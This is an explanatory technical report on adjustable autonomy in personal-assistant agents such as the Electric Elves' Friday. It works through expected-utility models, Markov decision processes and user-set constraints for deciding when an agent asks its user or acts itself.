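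A strategy can also include other deciders. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system of cooperating software agents in which an unanswered question goes to a supervisor when the waiting period ends. The supervisor can seek clarification, give the work to somebody else, or change the plan so that it no longer needs the answer. Before an agent starts a required wait, the system also checks that the recipient isn't waiting for that agent's work. The waiting periods are configured, like Friday's five minutes, but when one expires the agent can pass the question on instead of having to guess the answer.

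### How much a strategy is worth

The value of a strategy depends on how good a decision each decision-maker would make, when each is likely to respond, how much the team loses by waiting, and what the team gains and loses from a coordination change.

Decision quality, written Q, is the expected value of a decision made by a given person or agent, taking into account the harm from possible errors. In the first example of this report, the proxy that assigned a 70% probability to its user coming had a decision quality of 1. Quality can change as the person or agent gets more information.

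Response probability is the chance that whoever has control answers within a given time. The model represents it as the area under a curve P(t) up to that time.

Wait cost, W(t), is the team's total loss from waiting until time t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline. It rises faster for a large meeting than for a small one.

If somebody makes the decision at time t, the team gets Q(t) − W(t). The value of a strategy is the average of this quantity over all the times at which the decision might come. Suppose the agent asks the human and takes control back at time T. The expected utility is

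EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

where S(T) is the chance that the human is still silent at T. The integral adds up the cases in which she replies in time, and the last term covers the case in which the agent has to decide. A longer strategy needs another integral for each further stretch in which somebody has control.

A coordination change has a size and a price. Suppose the agent delays a meeting by 15 minutes when it is already 20 minutes overdue. The team doesn't get back what it has lost so far, but from then on the wait cost grows only as fast as it did when the meeting was five minutes overdue. If the delay happens at time Δ and has size v, the total wait cost at a later time t is

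W(Δ) + W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)

and the agent also pays the price of the delay. (The formula in the running text of the paper has the wrong sign in front of W(Δ − v), but the equations for complete strategies have the right one.)

### When the agent should take control back

The following numbers are invented, but the curves have the same shape as those in the example in Scerri and colleagues' appendix. The human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2, however late they come. The wait cost after t minutes is 0.1e^(0.1t), which is 0.1 when the meeting is due to start, 0.7 after 20 minutes, 2.0 after 30 minutes and 40 after an hour. The human's response time averages 60 minutes and is memoryless, meaning she is just as likely to reply in the next minute after a long silence as after a short one.

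Suppose she has been silent for T minutes and the agent is considering waiting one more. There is a 1 in 60 chance that it will get a decision worth 8 more than its own, so the average gain is 8/60, or 0.133. The loss is the marginal wait cost, the rate at which the wait cost is rising at that moment, which is 0.01e^(0.1T) a minute. At the start this is only 0.01, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. It reaches 0.133 at 25.9 minutes, and the agent should then take control back. In general, control should return when

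marginal wait cost = response rate × gap in decision quality

Setting the derivative of EU(HA) with respect to T to zero gives the same condition.

The human has a 35% chance of replying within 25.9 minutes. The average quality of the decision is therefore 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 2, or about 4.80. Waiting reduces this by an average of 1.02, which leaves 3.79 after rounding. With a five-minute time-out, the human has only an 8% chance of replying first, and the strategy is worth 2.48, not much better than the 1.90 the agent gets by deciding at once.

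Now suppose the human takes five minutes on average to reply. One more minute of waiting brings an average gain of 1.6, and the marginal wait cost stays below that until about 51 minutes. The best strategy is worth 9.80, while a five-minute time-out is worth only 6.92, because 37% of the time the agent makes a poor decision when the human would probably have replied within a few more minutes.

| Mean time to reply | Act at once | Five-minute time-out | Best time to take control back | Value at that time |
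|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.90 | 6.92 | 51 minutes | 9.80 |
| 60 minutes | 1.90 | 2.48 | 25.9 minutes | 3.79 |
| 600 minutes | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.9 minutes | 1.91 |

The agent should be willing to wait longest for the person who replies fastest, because each minute of waiting is more likely to bring an answer and so justifies a greater loss from delay. The agent will hardly ever wait the full 51 minutes, since the chance of getting no reply for that long is about 1 in 25,000. If the human took more than 800 minutes on average to reply, the agent shouldn't ask at all.

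Five minutes can be the right wait if the agent's own decision is good enough. If that decision were worth 9 instead of 2, the best time to take control back from a person whose mean reply time is 60 minutes would be 5.1 minutes, compared with 27 minutes if it were worth 1. Scerri and colleagues make the same point about Friday's time-out, which worked well when the user's decision was about as good as Friday's and very badly when it was ten times as good.

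### Whether to take it back at all

Scerri and colleagues derive three lemmas that narrow down the strategies an agent needs to consider. Lemma 1 concerns strategies that end with the human in control. The agent should add a final A to such a strategy if, at some moment before the deadline, the team's expected further wait cost, given that the human hasn't replied yet, is greater than the gap in decision quality.

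With the fast replier, the expected further wait cost passes 8 after about 44 minutes. From then on, the agent does better to decide immediately than to wait until she replies. Waiting until minute 51 and then deciding is slightly better still, so the agent can use the lemma to determine whether to take control back, but not the best time to do so. In this case, the final A adds only 0.0003 to the value of the strategy.

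With the slow replier, the value of strategy H depends heavily on how long the wait cost rises. H is worth −7.8 if the cost stops rising after an hour, but about −2,600 if it rises for two. An exponential curve exaggerates the loss from such a long silence, but even the one-hour figure is far below the 1.90 that the agent would get by deciding at once. Friday's first version took this risk each time it asked a question.

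The result is different if the wait cost rises at a steady rate. Suppose the team loses 0.1 for every minute without a decision, and the human again takes 60 minutes on average to reply. Waiting another minute loses 0.1 but gains 0.133 on average, so the agent should wait. The comparison is the same after half an hour of silence. The team has lost 3 by then, but taking control back wouldn't recover that loss, and the human is as likely to reply in the next minute as she was at the start. The agent should therefore ask the human and never take control back. This strategy is worth 10 − 60 × 0.1 = 4 on average.

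If the team loses 0.2 a minute instead, waiting is a bad idea from the start. The agent should decide at once, which is worth 2, whereas asking and waiting would be worth −2. One of these two one-shot choices is always best, even though a whole team is waiting, so the agent should not ask first and take control back later in either case.

An agent waiting for a reply has a reason to change its mind only if the comparison between waiting and deciding for itself changes. The wait cost may accelerate, the chance of a reply may fall, or the agent's own decision may improve. In the office model, the reason is the accelerating wait cost, which Scerri and colleagues assumed because a long delay is much worse than a short one. They chose an exponential curve because it made the mathematics cleaner, but note that another curve, such as a polynomial, would also have been possible.

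The harm from delay could plausibly accelerate if people have other appointments after the meeting, because a long delay disrupts those too. But if five colleagues are just sitting in a room, they lose about as much time in the twentieth minute as in the first. The case for taking control back therefore depends partly on how quickly harm is assumed to grow, and the builders chose that curve for convenience.

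### Buying time with a delay

In the example with the slow replier and the accelerating wait cost, the agent could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if she hasn't replied by minute 20. The wait cost would then grow at the rate it had 15 minutes earlier, so the marginal wait cost would take 15 minutes longer to reach 0.133. The agent would take back control at 40.9 minutes instead of 25.9, which would raise the human's chance of replying first from 35% to 49%. This strategy, written HDHA, is worth 4.67 before subtracting the penalty for the delay.

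That is 0.89 more than the strategy without a delay. About a third of the gain comes from lower wait costs before minute 25.9, and the rest comes from giving the human longer to reply. The agent incurs the penalty for the delay only if she has not replied by minute 20, which has a 72% probability. The delay is therefore worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.89/0.72, or about 1.24.

Lemma 2 is the general form of this test. An agent should include a coordination change if the expected value it adds to the strategy is greater than the value lost in making the change.

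If the delay's price is 1, the best time for the delay is about minute 7.6, rather than minute 20. Putting it off for a minute saves the agent the price if the human replies in that minute, an average saving of 1/60, but the meeting keeps accumulating wait cost at the higher rate. A 15-minute delay removes about 78% of the marginal wait cost, since e^(−1.5) is 0.22, and the value of that reduction equals 1/60 at about 7.6 minutes. A delay at that time makes the strategy worth 4.11 after its price, compared with 3.95 for a delay at minute 20 and 3.79 for no delay.

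Delays are most useful with people who reply neither very quickly nor very slowly. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes as soon as it is due to start raises the value, before subtracting the penalty for the delay, by 1.29 when the mean reply time is 60 minutes. The increase is only 0.08 when the mean is five minutes, because the person would probably have replied soon anyway, and 0.12 when it is 600 minutes, because she probably won't reply even with the extra time. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the value of a delay against the response rate.

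They also found fewer uses for a delay when the wait cost accelerates more slowly. If it rises at a constant rate, a delay has no value in this model, because each minute adds the same amount whether the meeting is five minutes overdue or 20. This seems wrong for an office, where people who know that a meeting will start at a quarter past can go back to their desks. Each minute of an announced delay should therefore add less to the wait cost than a minute of an unexplained one. To account for this, an agent would need a separate wait cost for each case.

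### How many delays

If one delay is worthwhile, a second might be too. Suppose the agent delays the meeting at minute 20 and the human still hasn't replied at minute 35. The postponed meeting is now 20 minutes overdue, and because her response time is memoryless, she is as likely to reply as before. The agent faces the same choice as at minute 20, so another delay is again worth up to 1.24. If each delay carries a penalty of 1, the agent should postpone the meeting every 15 minutes until she replies. It would do so 3.2 times on average, and the strategy would be worth 4.55.

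The agent in this example behaves much like the Friday agent that delayed one meeting almost 50 times. That Friday didn't plan ahead at all, but planning ahead doesn't rule out repeated delays. The agent here considers every later step and still has no reason to stop delaying, because neither the harm from a delay nor the chance of a reply ever changes.

In an office, the penalty for a delay does change. Scerri and colleagues point out that the third postponement of a meeting annoys people much more than the first. If the first three delays each carry a penalty of 1 and all later ones a penalty of 2, the agent should delay the meeting at most three times. If only the first delay has a penalty of 1, it should delay the meeting once. The best number depends on how many delays have the lower penalty, and by Lemma 3, for any number of delays there is some problem in which exactly that number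 is best.

An agent that plans ahead can also replace several short delays with one long one. In the example, the strategy is worth 5.64 with a single 30-minute delay at minute 20 and 5.36 with two 15-minute delays at minutes 20 and 35, before subtracting the penalties for delaying. The long delay is better even if its penalty is twice that of a short one.

Together, the three lemmas imply that no single strategy is best in every situation. A longer strategy isn't always better than a shorter one, and under some conditions simply acting or simply asking is best. Scerri and colleagues used the model to predict that Friday would need different strategies for different meetings and user locations, and that most of these strategies should end with Friday making the decision.

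### What the agent has to know

All these calculations assume the agent has accurate values for how quickly the human replies, how fast the harm from waiting grows, and how good each decision would be. Scerri and colleagues used rough values. They estimated the average reply time at five minutes when the user was at her workstation, an hour when Friday contacted her on a Palm, and two days for questions about giving a presentation.

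Overestimating the human's average response time does much less harm here than underestimating it. If the agent believes she takes 60 minutes on average when she really takes five, it will take control back at 25.9 minutes instead of 51, and the strategy will be worth 9.76 instead of 9.80. If it believes she takes five minutes when she really takes 60, it will wait up to 51 minutes, and the strategy will be worth −1.65 instead of 3.79, which is worse than not asking her at all. An agent that is unsure about the response rate should therefore lean towards the slower estimate, at least when the wait cost accelerates as sharply as it does in this example.

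The assumption that answers are memoryless is doubtful. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), a review of research on social behaviour, reports that the time τ people take to answer an email roughly follows a 1/τ curve. This makes a reply after ten hours about a tenth as likely as a reply after one hour, whereas memoryless answers with a mean of one hour would make it about 1/8,000 as likely. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* shows the same 1/τ pattern for a single email user, and *Experiments on Internet Response* also found that email reply times didn't fit the exponential curve that memoryless answers produce.

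If reply times follow such a curve, the longer the human has been silent, the longer she is likely to stay silent. The agent then has a reason to take control back even if the wait cost is steady. Suppose that after t minutes of silence, the human's chance of replying in the next minute is 1/(40 + t), so that half of her replies come within 40 minutes. With a wait cost of 0.1 a minute and a quality gap of 8, the agent should take control back at minute 40, when the average gain from waiting another minute has fallen to 8/80, or 0.1. If her reply times were memoryless with a mean of 60 minutes, the agent would wait indefinitely.

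The same change makes little difference when the wait cost accelerates. In the earlier example, it would move the best time from 25.9 minutes to about 25. The email evidence also applies imperfectly to the office, because *Experiments on Internet Response* describes how people reply without a formal deadline, while a meeting about to start gives the user one.

Part of the pattern may come from mixing different situations. Suppose that a user is equally likely to be at her desk, where she takes five minutes on average to reply, or away from it, where she takes 60, and that her reply times are memoryless in each place. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that she is at her desk has fallen from 50% to 14%, so an agent that doesn't know where she is should expect a longer remaining wait than it did at first. If the agent knows where she is, the memoryless assumption is more reasonable. But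 other things also affect reply times. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) found that replies between two people became faster as an email exchange went on, except for the last one, which was much slower.

Assuming that decision quality is constant causes a different problem. Suppose the slow replier's colleagues give up and leave after 40 minutes, so the wait cost stops rising. If her answer is worth 10 whenever it comes, the best strategy is now to ask and wait as long as she takes. That strategy is worth 6.66, compared with 3.79 for taking control back at 25.9 minutes, but only because an answer still counts as 10 after everyone has left. If answers after minute 40 are worth nothing, the value of waiting falls to 1.52 and the agent should again take control back at 25.9 minutes. The general model allows quality to vary over time, but the simplified version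 that Scerri and colleagues used for the office doesn't.

The agent's own decision may also improve while it waits, for example because the user's GPS unit shows her getting closer to the building. If the value of its decision starts at 2 and rises by 0.1 each minute, the best time to take control back from the slow replier moves from 25.9 to about 29 minutes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this possibility by letting an agent with a pending question continue work that doesn't depend on the answer or search existing records for it. If the agent finds the answer, it withdraws the question and takes the decision back because it no longer needs the human, rather than because further delay would harm the team.

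That model also has several agents sharing one human who is available only some of the time. Scerri and colleagues consider each decision in isolation, and they acknowledge that this leaves out how decisions affect one another. If an agent sends its user many questions at once, she is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Decisions by different agents also interact. If another attendee's Friday is about to delay the meeting, this user's Friday may not need to ask her anything yet. If the other Friday is going to keep waiting for its own user, this one has less to gain by taking control back.

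The user's situation can also change after the agent has asked. Suppose she is at her desk when Friday sends the question but leaves for her car two minutes later. Her average time to reply rises from five minutes to 60, and the best time for Friday to take back control falls from 51 minutes to 25.9. If Friday kept to times fixed at the start, it would wait about twice as long as it should, so it has to reconsider its next step whenever she moves.

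## Computing the choice with a Markov decision process

A fixed strategy specifies what to do as time passes, but not what to do if the user moves. Friday could store a separate strategy for each place and switch between them, but its first choice should still allow for the chance that she leaves her desk.

A policy deals with both difficulties. It gives an action for every state, so if the state includes the user's location, the action can change when she moves. The calculation also accounts for how likely she is to move. Scerri and colleagues describe a policy as a combination of many transfer-of-control strategies, with the user's situation determining which one Friday follows. Under one policy they computed, Friday asks its user, waits, and in some circumstances then delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority (strategy HD). If she answers first, the same policy produces strategy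 H.

### States, actions and rewards

Scerri and colleagues start with an abstract MDP that could fit many problems besides meetings. Each state records who has control of the decision, whether that person or agent has answered, and the current time interval. The process ends when somebody answers or the deadline arrives.

The agent can transfer control to anyone able to decide, including itself. It can also wait or make a coordination change. Waiting makes sense if the situation is likely to improve. At eight o'clock a user may have little idea whether she will be on time for a ten o'clock meeting, so Friday may do better to ask her at a quarter to ten.

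| Action | Time it takes | What may follow | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask somebody | One interval | An answer or silence | Adds the quality of an answer, or subtracts the interval's wait cost if none comes |
| Wait | One interval | An answer from whoever has control, or silence | Same as for asking |
| Decide alone | None | The agent's decision | Adds the quality of that decision |
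| Delay (D) | None | A return to an earlier time relative to the meeting | Subtracts the price of the delay |

An interval's wait cost is the increase in the total wait cost W during that interval. The paper's table of rewards lists the wait costs and the cost of a delay without minus signs, but the text describes them as costs. An agent that counted them as positive rewards would keep delaying the meeting to collect them.

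Scerri and colleagues calculate the chance of an answer in each interval as the area under the response probability curve P(t) over that interval. This is the chance as judged at the outset, but an MDP needs the chance given that the user hasn't answered yet. For a memoryless user who takes 60 minutes on average, that chance is 8% in every five-minute interval, whereas the printed formula gives only 3% after an hour of silence. Dividing the formula's result by the chance that the user is still silent when the interval begins gives the correct value.

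An MDP is "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. If something in the past matters to the decision, the designer has to include it in the state.

### A small example by hand

The following MDP has three intervals and illustrative numbers. If the agent asks, the user answers during the interval with probability 0.5, and her answer is worth 10. The agent can instead decide by itself at the start of any interval, which is worth 2. The team loses 1 in the first interval, 3 in the second and 8 in the third, whether or not the user answers. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the agent gets nothing more.

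The easiest way to solve this is to start with the last interval and work backwards. Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the values of being at the start of each interval and choosing the best actions from then on.

- Third interval: asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 and acting is worth 2, so the agent should act and V₃ = 2.
- Second interval: asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 3 = 3, so the agent should ask and V₂ = 3.
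- First interval: asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 5.5, so the agent should ask and V₁ = 5.5.

The policy is therefore to ask twice and then act. In the abstract MDP, the team incurs an interval's wait cost only if no answer comes. Using that rule here would raise the first two values to 6.75 and 4.5 without changing the policy. The difference shrinks as the intervals get shorter.

The example so far has no locations. Suppose the user starts at her desk, and if she hasn't answered by the end of the first interval, there is a 40% chance that she has gone out. While she is out, she answers with a probability of only 0.1 per interval. Asking her in the second interval would then be worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −0.2, so the agent should act. If she is still at her desk, it should ask again as before. The value from the start is

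0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) − 1 = 5.3

No strategy fixed at the start does as well as the policy. Asking for one interval and then acting is worth 5, and asking for two intervals wherever she is and then acting is worth 4.86. The policy gains 0.3 over the better of these by waiting for her only when she is still likely to answer, which requires the agent to notice that she has left.

### Value iteration and repeated delays

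Now leave her movements aside and allow the agent to make a delay in the third interval. The delay costs 0.5 and returns the agent to the second interval. Working backwards no longer settles the values, because each of the last two depends on the other:

- V₂ = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V₃ − 3 = 2 + 0.5 × V₃
- V₃ = V₂ − 0.5, provided that this is more than the 2 the agent gets by acting

The solution is V₃ = 3 and V₂ = 3.5, which makes V₁ = 5.75. Delaying is better than acting, so the policy is now to ask twice, delay, and then alternate between asking and delaying until the user answers.

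Two equations are easy to solve, but a realistic problem has thousands of states and several possible actions in each. Value iteration is a standard method for such problems. It starts with a rough value for every state and improves all the values in repeated sweeps. In each sweep, the new value of a state s is

V_new(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_old(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state will be s′. For each action, the computer adds the immediate reward to the average old value of the states that may follow, and it keeps the highest total.

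A convenient starting value in the example is 2 for every state, which is what the agent gets by acting at once.

| Sweep | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | Best action in the third interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | Act |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Act |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Delay |
| 4 | 5.625 | 3.25 | 2.75 | Delay |
| 6 | 5.688 | 3.375 | 2.875 | Delay |
| Limit | 5.75 | 3.5 | 3 | Delay |

In the first sweep, a delay appears to be worth only 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, because the old value of the second interval doesn't yet include the benefit of asking. In the second sweep, that value has risen to 3, so a delay is worth 2.5 and replaces acting. The policy is correct from then on, although the values are still rising. The remaining error in V₃ halves every two sweeps, because the agent has a 50% chance of returning to the third interval.

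The successive values of V₃ also show that most of the benefit of delaying comes from the first delay. An agent would get 2.5 from the third interval onwards if it could delay only once, 2.75 if it could delay twice, and 2.875 if it could delay three times.

The result resembles the almost 50 delays made by Friday, although this agent plans ahead and counts a penalty for each delay. It keeps delaying because each delay returns it to exactly the same state, and a policy gives only one action for each state.

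If the user does answer half the time, the repetition does little harm. The agent would make a third delay in only one case out of 16, and a tenth in about one out of 2,000. By the tenth delay, a human assistant would suspect that the user had lost her phone, but the agent would still assume a 50% chance of an answer, because the state does not record how often she has failed to respond.

The remedy is to count earlier delays in the state and raise the price. Suppose the first delay costs 0.5, the second 0.75 and any later one 1.5. The second and third intervals now need a separate state for each number of past delays:

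- After two delays, another would be worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the agent should act in the third interval and get 2.
- After one delay, another is worth 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, so the agent should delay again. This raises the value of the second interval to 2 + 0.5 × 2.25 = 3.125.
- Before any delay, the first one is worth 3.125 − 0.5 = 2.625, so the agent should make it.

The agent now delays at most twice before it decides by itself. The value from the start is 5.66.

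A simpler remedy is to ban delays after a certain number. If the penalty stays at 0.5 and the agent may delay only three times, the value from the start is 5.72, compared with 5.75 with no limit. The ban matters much more if the estimated chance of an answer is wrong. Suppose the user answers with a probability of 0.1 per interval, but the agent's estimate is still 0.5. Without a ban, the agent delays about eight times on average and the true value of its policy is −22, compared with −6.1 with the ban. Acting at once would have been better, but the ban avoids much of the loss and lowers the value only slightly when the estimate is right.

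### The meeting model

In Friday's model for meetings, the penalty for a delay depends on how many times the meeting has been rescheduled, how many people are attending, how long the delay is, and how much time remains until the original starting time. The penalty is infinite from the fourth rescheduling onward. Any policy with a chance of making a fourth delay therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent never chooses one.

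The model has about 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divides time finely. With only three actions in each state, the number of policies would have more than 1,300 digits. Value iteration makes the problem manageable because each sweep compares a few actions in each state without listing whole policies.

Scerri and colleagues distinguish three expectations to describe what the team knows. For example, a team may have planned to meet at 3:00 and then delayed the meeting to 3:15, while one member's agent predicts that she won't arrive until 3:30. The gap between 3:00 and 3:15 measures how far the team has already changed its plans. The gap between 3:15 and 3:30 is an error in the team's current information, which the agent can correct by requesting another delay.

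Friday uses its user's location to assess whether she will be on time for a meeting, rather than storing a separate estimate of when she will arrive. A user who is away from the department shortly before a meeting, for example, is unlikely to be on time. The model also includes the chance that she will move during each interval, such as from her office to the meeting room. Friday may therefore wait before acting if there is a good chance that she will set off in the next few minutes.

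The reward function for a meeting has the following form, with all costs written as losses:

R = Q_H − λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ − λ₄f₄

Q_H is the quality of the human's answer and counts only if she gives one. The other four terms each have a weight, λ.

- f₁ is the price of changing the schedule and includes the ban on a fourth delay.
- f₂ is the cost of making people wait. It depends on the meeting and on how late the user arrives, and is zero if she is on time.
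- f₃ is the value of the meeting itself. If she attends, it equals the meeting's own value plus the value of her contribution. If the others meet without her, only the first part remains, and if there is no meeting, f₃ is zero.
- f₄ is the cost of asking her, which is higher for a message to her phone than for a dialog box on her workstation.

Scerri and colleagues merged two terms of the general function into f₂ for the meeting version, because both result in people waiting for the user. One term covers the time the team waits without news, and the other covers the gap between what the team expects and what the agent expects.

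These terms supply information that the decision trees lacked. If Friday cancels a meeting, the team loses all of f₃, which can be very large for a meeting with the division director. A user who is unimportant to a large meeting adds little to f₃, so Friday has less reason to delay everyone for her.

To estimate the quality of its own decision, Friday weighs the possible outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user may be 15 minutes late, that the team loses 6 if she is late for the meeting, and that it loses 2 if the meeting is delayed by 15 minutes. If Friday announces that she will be on time, the average loss is 6 times the probability that she is late. If it delays the meeting, the loss is 2, even if she arrives at the original time. A delay is therefore better when the probability that she will be late is more than one-third. Friday should delay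 the meeting for a user who is across town five minutes before it starts, but not for one who is in the corridor outside.

The model treats the user's own answers as more reliable. If she requests a 15-minute delay, the model has her arriving 15 minutes later. This somewhat overstates the value of asking her, because people often underestimate how long a journey will take.

Scerri and colleagues built a similar MDP for choosing a presenter, but without a delay action. The state mainly records how good the best bid is and how far it leads the second best. As more people bid, the agent's own decision becomes more reliable. If everybody has bid and one person clearly stands out, the agent can close the auction without waiting for the team leader.

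### Time steps and missing information

Dividing time into intervals makes the calculation possible, but long intervals can prevent the agent from acting at the best moment. In the last section's example with the slow replier, the agent's best plan was to take control back after 25.9 minutes, which was worth 3.79. If it can act only every five minutes, it gets 3.78, and with half-hour intervals it gets 3.71. With hour-long intervals, even one interval is too long to wait, so the agent should decide at once and get only 1.90.

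Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, argue that dividing time into steps creates a serious problem when a team has only seconds to act. Coarse steps can miss the opportunity altogether, while very fine ones produce so many states that the calculation becomes too slow. Their model treats time as continuous. They accept that the earlier approach succeeded in offices, where a five-minute error usually matters little. For a single meeting, halving the intervals roughly doubles the number of states, which is still manageable.

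An MDP also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but Friday was often unsure where its user was. With a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. The user's silence counts as evidence too.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is more realistic but much harder to compute, because the agent needs an action for every combination of probabilities. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) made two of the fastest exact POMDP algorithms about ten times as fast, for use in personal assistants that do tasks such as rescheduling meetings. The difficulty of the computation helps explain why Friday used location as a rough guide instead of tracking every possibility.

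### Who sets the weights

The policy is optimal only for the rewards in the model. For the Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues set the weight for rescheduling to 2, the weight for keeping people waiting to 1, and the value of a meeting without the user to 0.25. Only the ratios matter, since doubling every reward and penalty would leave the policy unchanged. The designers don't report measuring how much their coworkers minded a delay or a wait, so the numbers seem to be their own judgement. That judgement was probably better than an outsider's, because they used the system themselves.

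An error in a weight has no effect until it changes which action is best. In the small example with unlimited delays, the agent should delay whenever the penalty for delay is less than 1. If its designer sets the penalty at 0.5 and colleagues really lose 0.9, the agent still chooses the right policy. If they really lose 3, it chooses the same policy, and the true value from the start is 4.5 instead of the 5.5 it could have had by never delaying. The computation still gives 5.75 because it uses the designer's penalty, so running more sweeps would not reveal the mistake. To find it, somebody has to compare the agent's behaviour with what the team wants.

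Scerri and colleagues later varied the weights and found that the policy changed little near the values they had used. This makes small errors in the weights less worrying, but it doesn't show that the values were fair to everyone involved.

Setting the weights raises a problem of fairness because an interruption bothers the user, while a delay mostly wastes her colleagues' time. The designer's weights determine how many minutes of their time justify asking her one question. LookOut could leave such choices to its user because she was the only person affected. If users of the Electric Elves could set all the weights, a user could give her colleagues' time a weight of zero, and Friday's calculation would again leave out the harm that repeated delays do to them.

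Users also differ in how much they want an agent to do, as the two users in the March 2000 trial by Scerri and colleagues did. A single set of weights would not satisfy both, and perhaps it shouldn't, because a user who insists on making every decision keeps others waiting whenever she doesn't answer. It seems reasonable for each user to set the weight on interrupting her and for the team to agree on the weights for delays and waiting. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) based one of their two formulations of adjustable autonomy on the user.

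The user may also know more than the designer about the probabilities, such as how quickly she answers her phone on a Friday afternoon. Scerri and colleagues doubted that a typical user could express this knowledge as transition probabilities and a reward function. Friday could learn it by observing her, but that might take a great many interactions, and its early mistakes would affect real meetings. A user who can't quantify how bad a noon meeting would be can still tell Friday never to schedule one.

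## Limits that users set in advance

Some users of the Electric Elves forbade their Fridays to move meetings to lunchtime. Scerri and colleagues had built a tool for entering such rules, which they call constraints. A user constraint forbids or requires certain states or actions, whatever their expected utility.

Friday already maximised expected utility, but it relied on its designers' estimates, which a user could sometimes improve on. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) argues that people who deal with agents also want safety guarantees, which may go beyond the designers' idea of the best behaviour.

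A penalty can't provide such a guarantee unless it is infinite. Suppose a noon meeting carries a penalty of 50. Friday would still schedule one if every alternative lost the team more than 50, and it would accept a 1% risk of a noon meeting for any gain over 0.5. The designers had already met this problem when they gave the fourth rescheduling of a meeting an infinite penalty. Constraints let users impose similar bans without changing the reward function.

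### What a user can forbid or require

The tool accepts constraints on states and on actions, and each constraint sets a probability that the agent's policy must achieve.

| Constraint | Condition on the policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Friday reaches the state | 0 |
| Forbidden action | Friday reaches the state and takes the action there | 0 |
| Required state | Friday eventually reaches the state | 1 |
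| Required action | Friday eventually reaches the state and takes the action there | 1 |

Users specify which states a rule covers by giving values for some of the states' features. The lunchtime rule needs only "meeting time = 12 PM", which covers every state with a noon meeting, wherever the user is and however many people are attending. The rule then bars Friday from delaying any meeting to noon.

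Some users instead forbade every action except asking the user when Friday was in certain states. A user might do this for when a meeting is due to start and she is in her office, if she knows that she always makes the decision herself in that situation. One constraint shown in the tool forces Friday to hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if it has already told the other attendees something about the user's plans.

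While the office rule applies, Friday can't take back control of the decision, so it follows strategy H and waits for the user's answer however long she takes. This does little harm if she replies within minutes, as she expects to. If she takes an hour, like the user in the earlier example, the team does far worse than if Friday had decided immediately by itself. Much of that loss falls on colleagues who had no part in setting her rule.

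### How a ban spreads backward

A constraint can rule out actions that look harmless, because they may lead to a state where Friday has no permitted action left. In an invented example, a meeting is due to start at 11:30, the user hasn't arrived, and her phone is off, so Friday can't ask her anything. It can only postpone the meeting by 15 minutes or announce that she isn't coming. She has set two constraints:

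- No meeting may take place at noon.
- Once Friday has postponed a meeting, it may not announce on its own that she isn't coming.

If she is still missing at 11:45, one of her rules forbids delaying the meeting again, to noon, and the other forbids the announcement. The 11:45 state therefore becomes forbidden too, although she never mentioned it, and so does any action that might lead to it, including the postponement at 11:30.

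The computer finds this by sweeping through the states repeatedly, as in value iteration.

| Sweep | Noon meeting | Still missing at 11:45 | Postponing at 11:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 2 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Now suppose there is a 95% chance that she arrives by 11:45. Postponing the meeting is worth 10 if she does and −5 if she doesn't, so it is worth 9.25 on average. Announcing that she isn't coming is worth 2, but Friday must still do that because postponing carries a 5% risk of reaching a forbidden state. Her two rules seem reasonable separately, but together they lower the team's average outcome by 7.25. She probably didn't foresee that they would prevent even one delay to an 11:30 meeting.

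### How the algorithm ranks actions

Ordinary value iteration gives each state one number, its expected utility. The version that Scerri and colleagues developed for constraints gives each state three values, written ⟨F, N, U⟩:

- F is true if the agent might violate a forbidding constraint from this state onward.
- N is the set of requiring constraints that the agent is certain to satisfy.
- U is the expected utility.

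The algorithm compares actions on F, then on N, and only then on U. In the example, postponing has the values ⟨true, ∅, 9.25⟩ and announcing has ⟨false, ∅, 2⟩, where ∅ means there are no required constraints to satisfy. The algorithm prefers announcing because it is better on F, even though its utility is lower.

F doesn't record how likely a violation is or how many constraints the agent would violate. If every available action carries some risk, an action that is certain to break a constraint ties on F with one that has a 1% chance of breaking it. The algorithm then chooses by N and U, and may pick the riskier action. A user would surely prefer the 1% risk, but Scerri and colleagues justify this by treating all violations as equally bad.

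The published formula ranks one action above another on N only if the first satisfies every requirement the second does and at least one more. If one action satisfies only requirement A and another only requirement B, the formula doesn't rank them.

A user may also forbid something that another of her rules requires. Friday then applies the ban and breaks the requirement, although its designers could reverse that priority. It can detect the conflict from the computed values and notify her, which helps because people who write rules one at a time may not notice how the rules interact.

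### What the two theorems guarantee

By Theorem 1, an agent that follows the computed policy from a given state has zero probability of violating any forbidding constraint if and only if F is false for that state. The proof groups states by the smallest number of steps in which a violation could occur. F is true by definition for states where a violation occurs at once, and it then becomes true for states one step away, two steps away and so on. F stays false for states from which no violation can occur.

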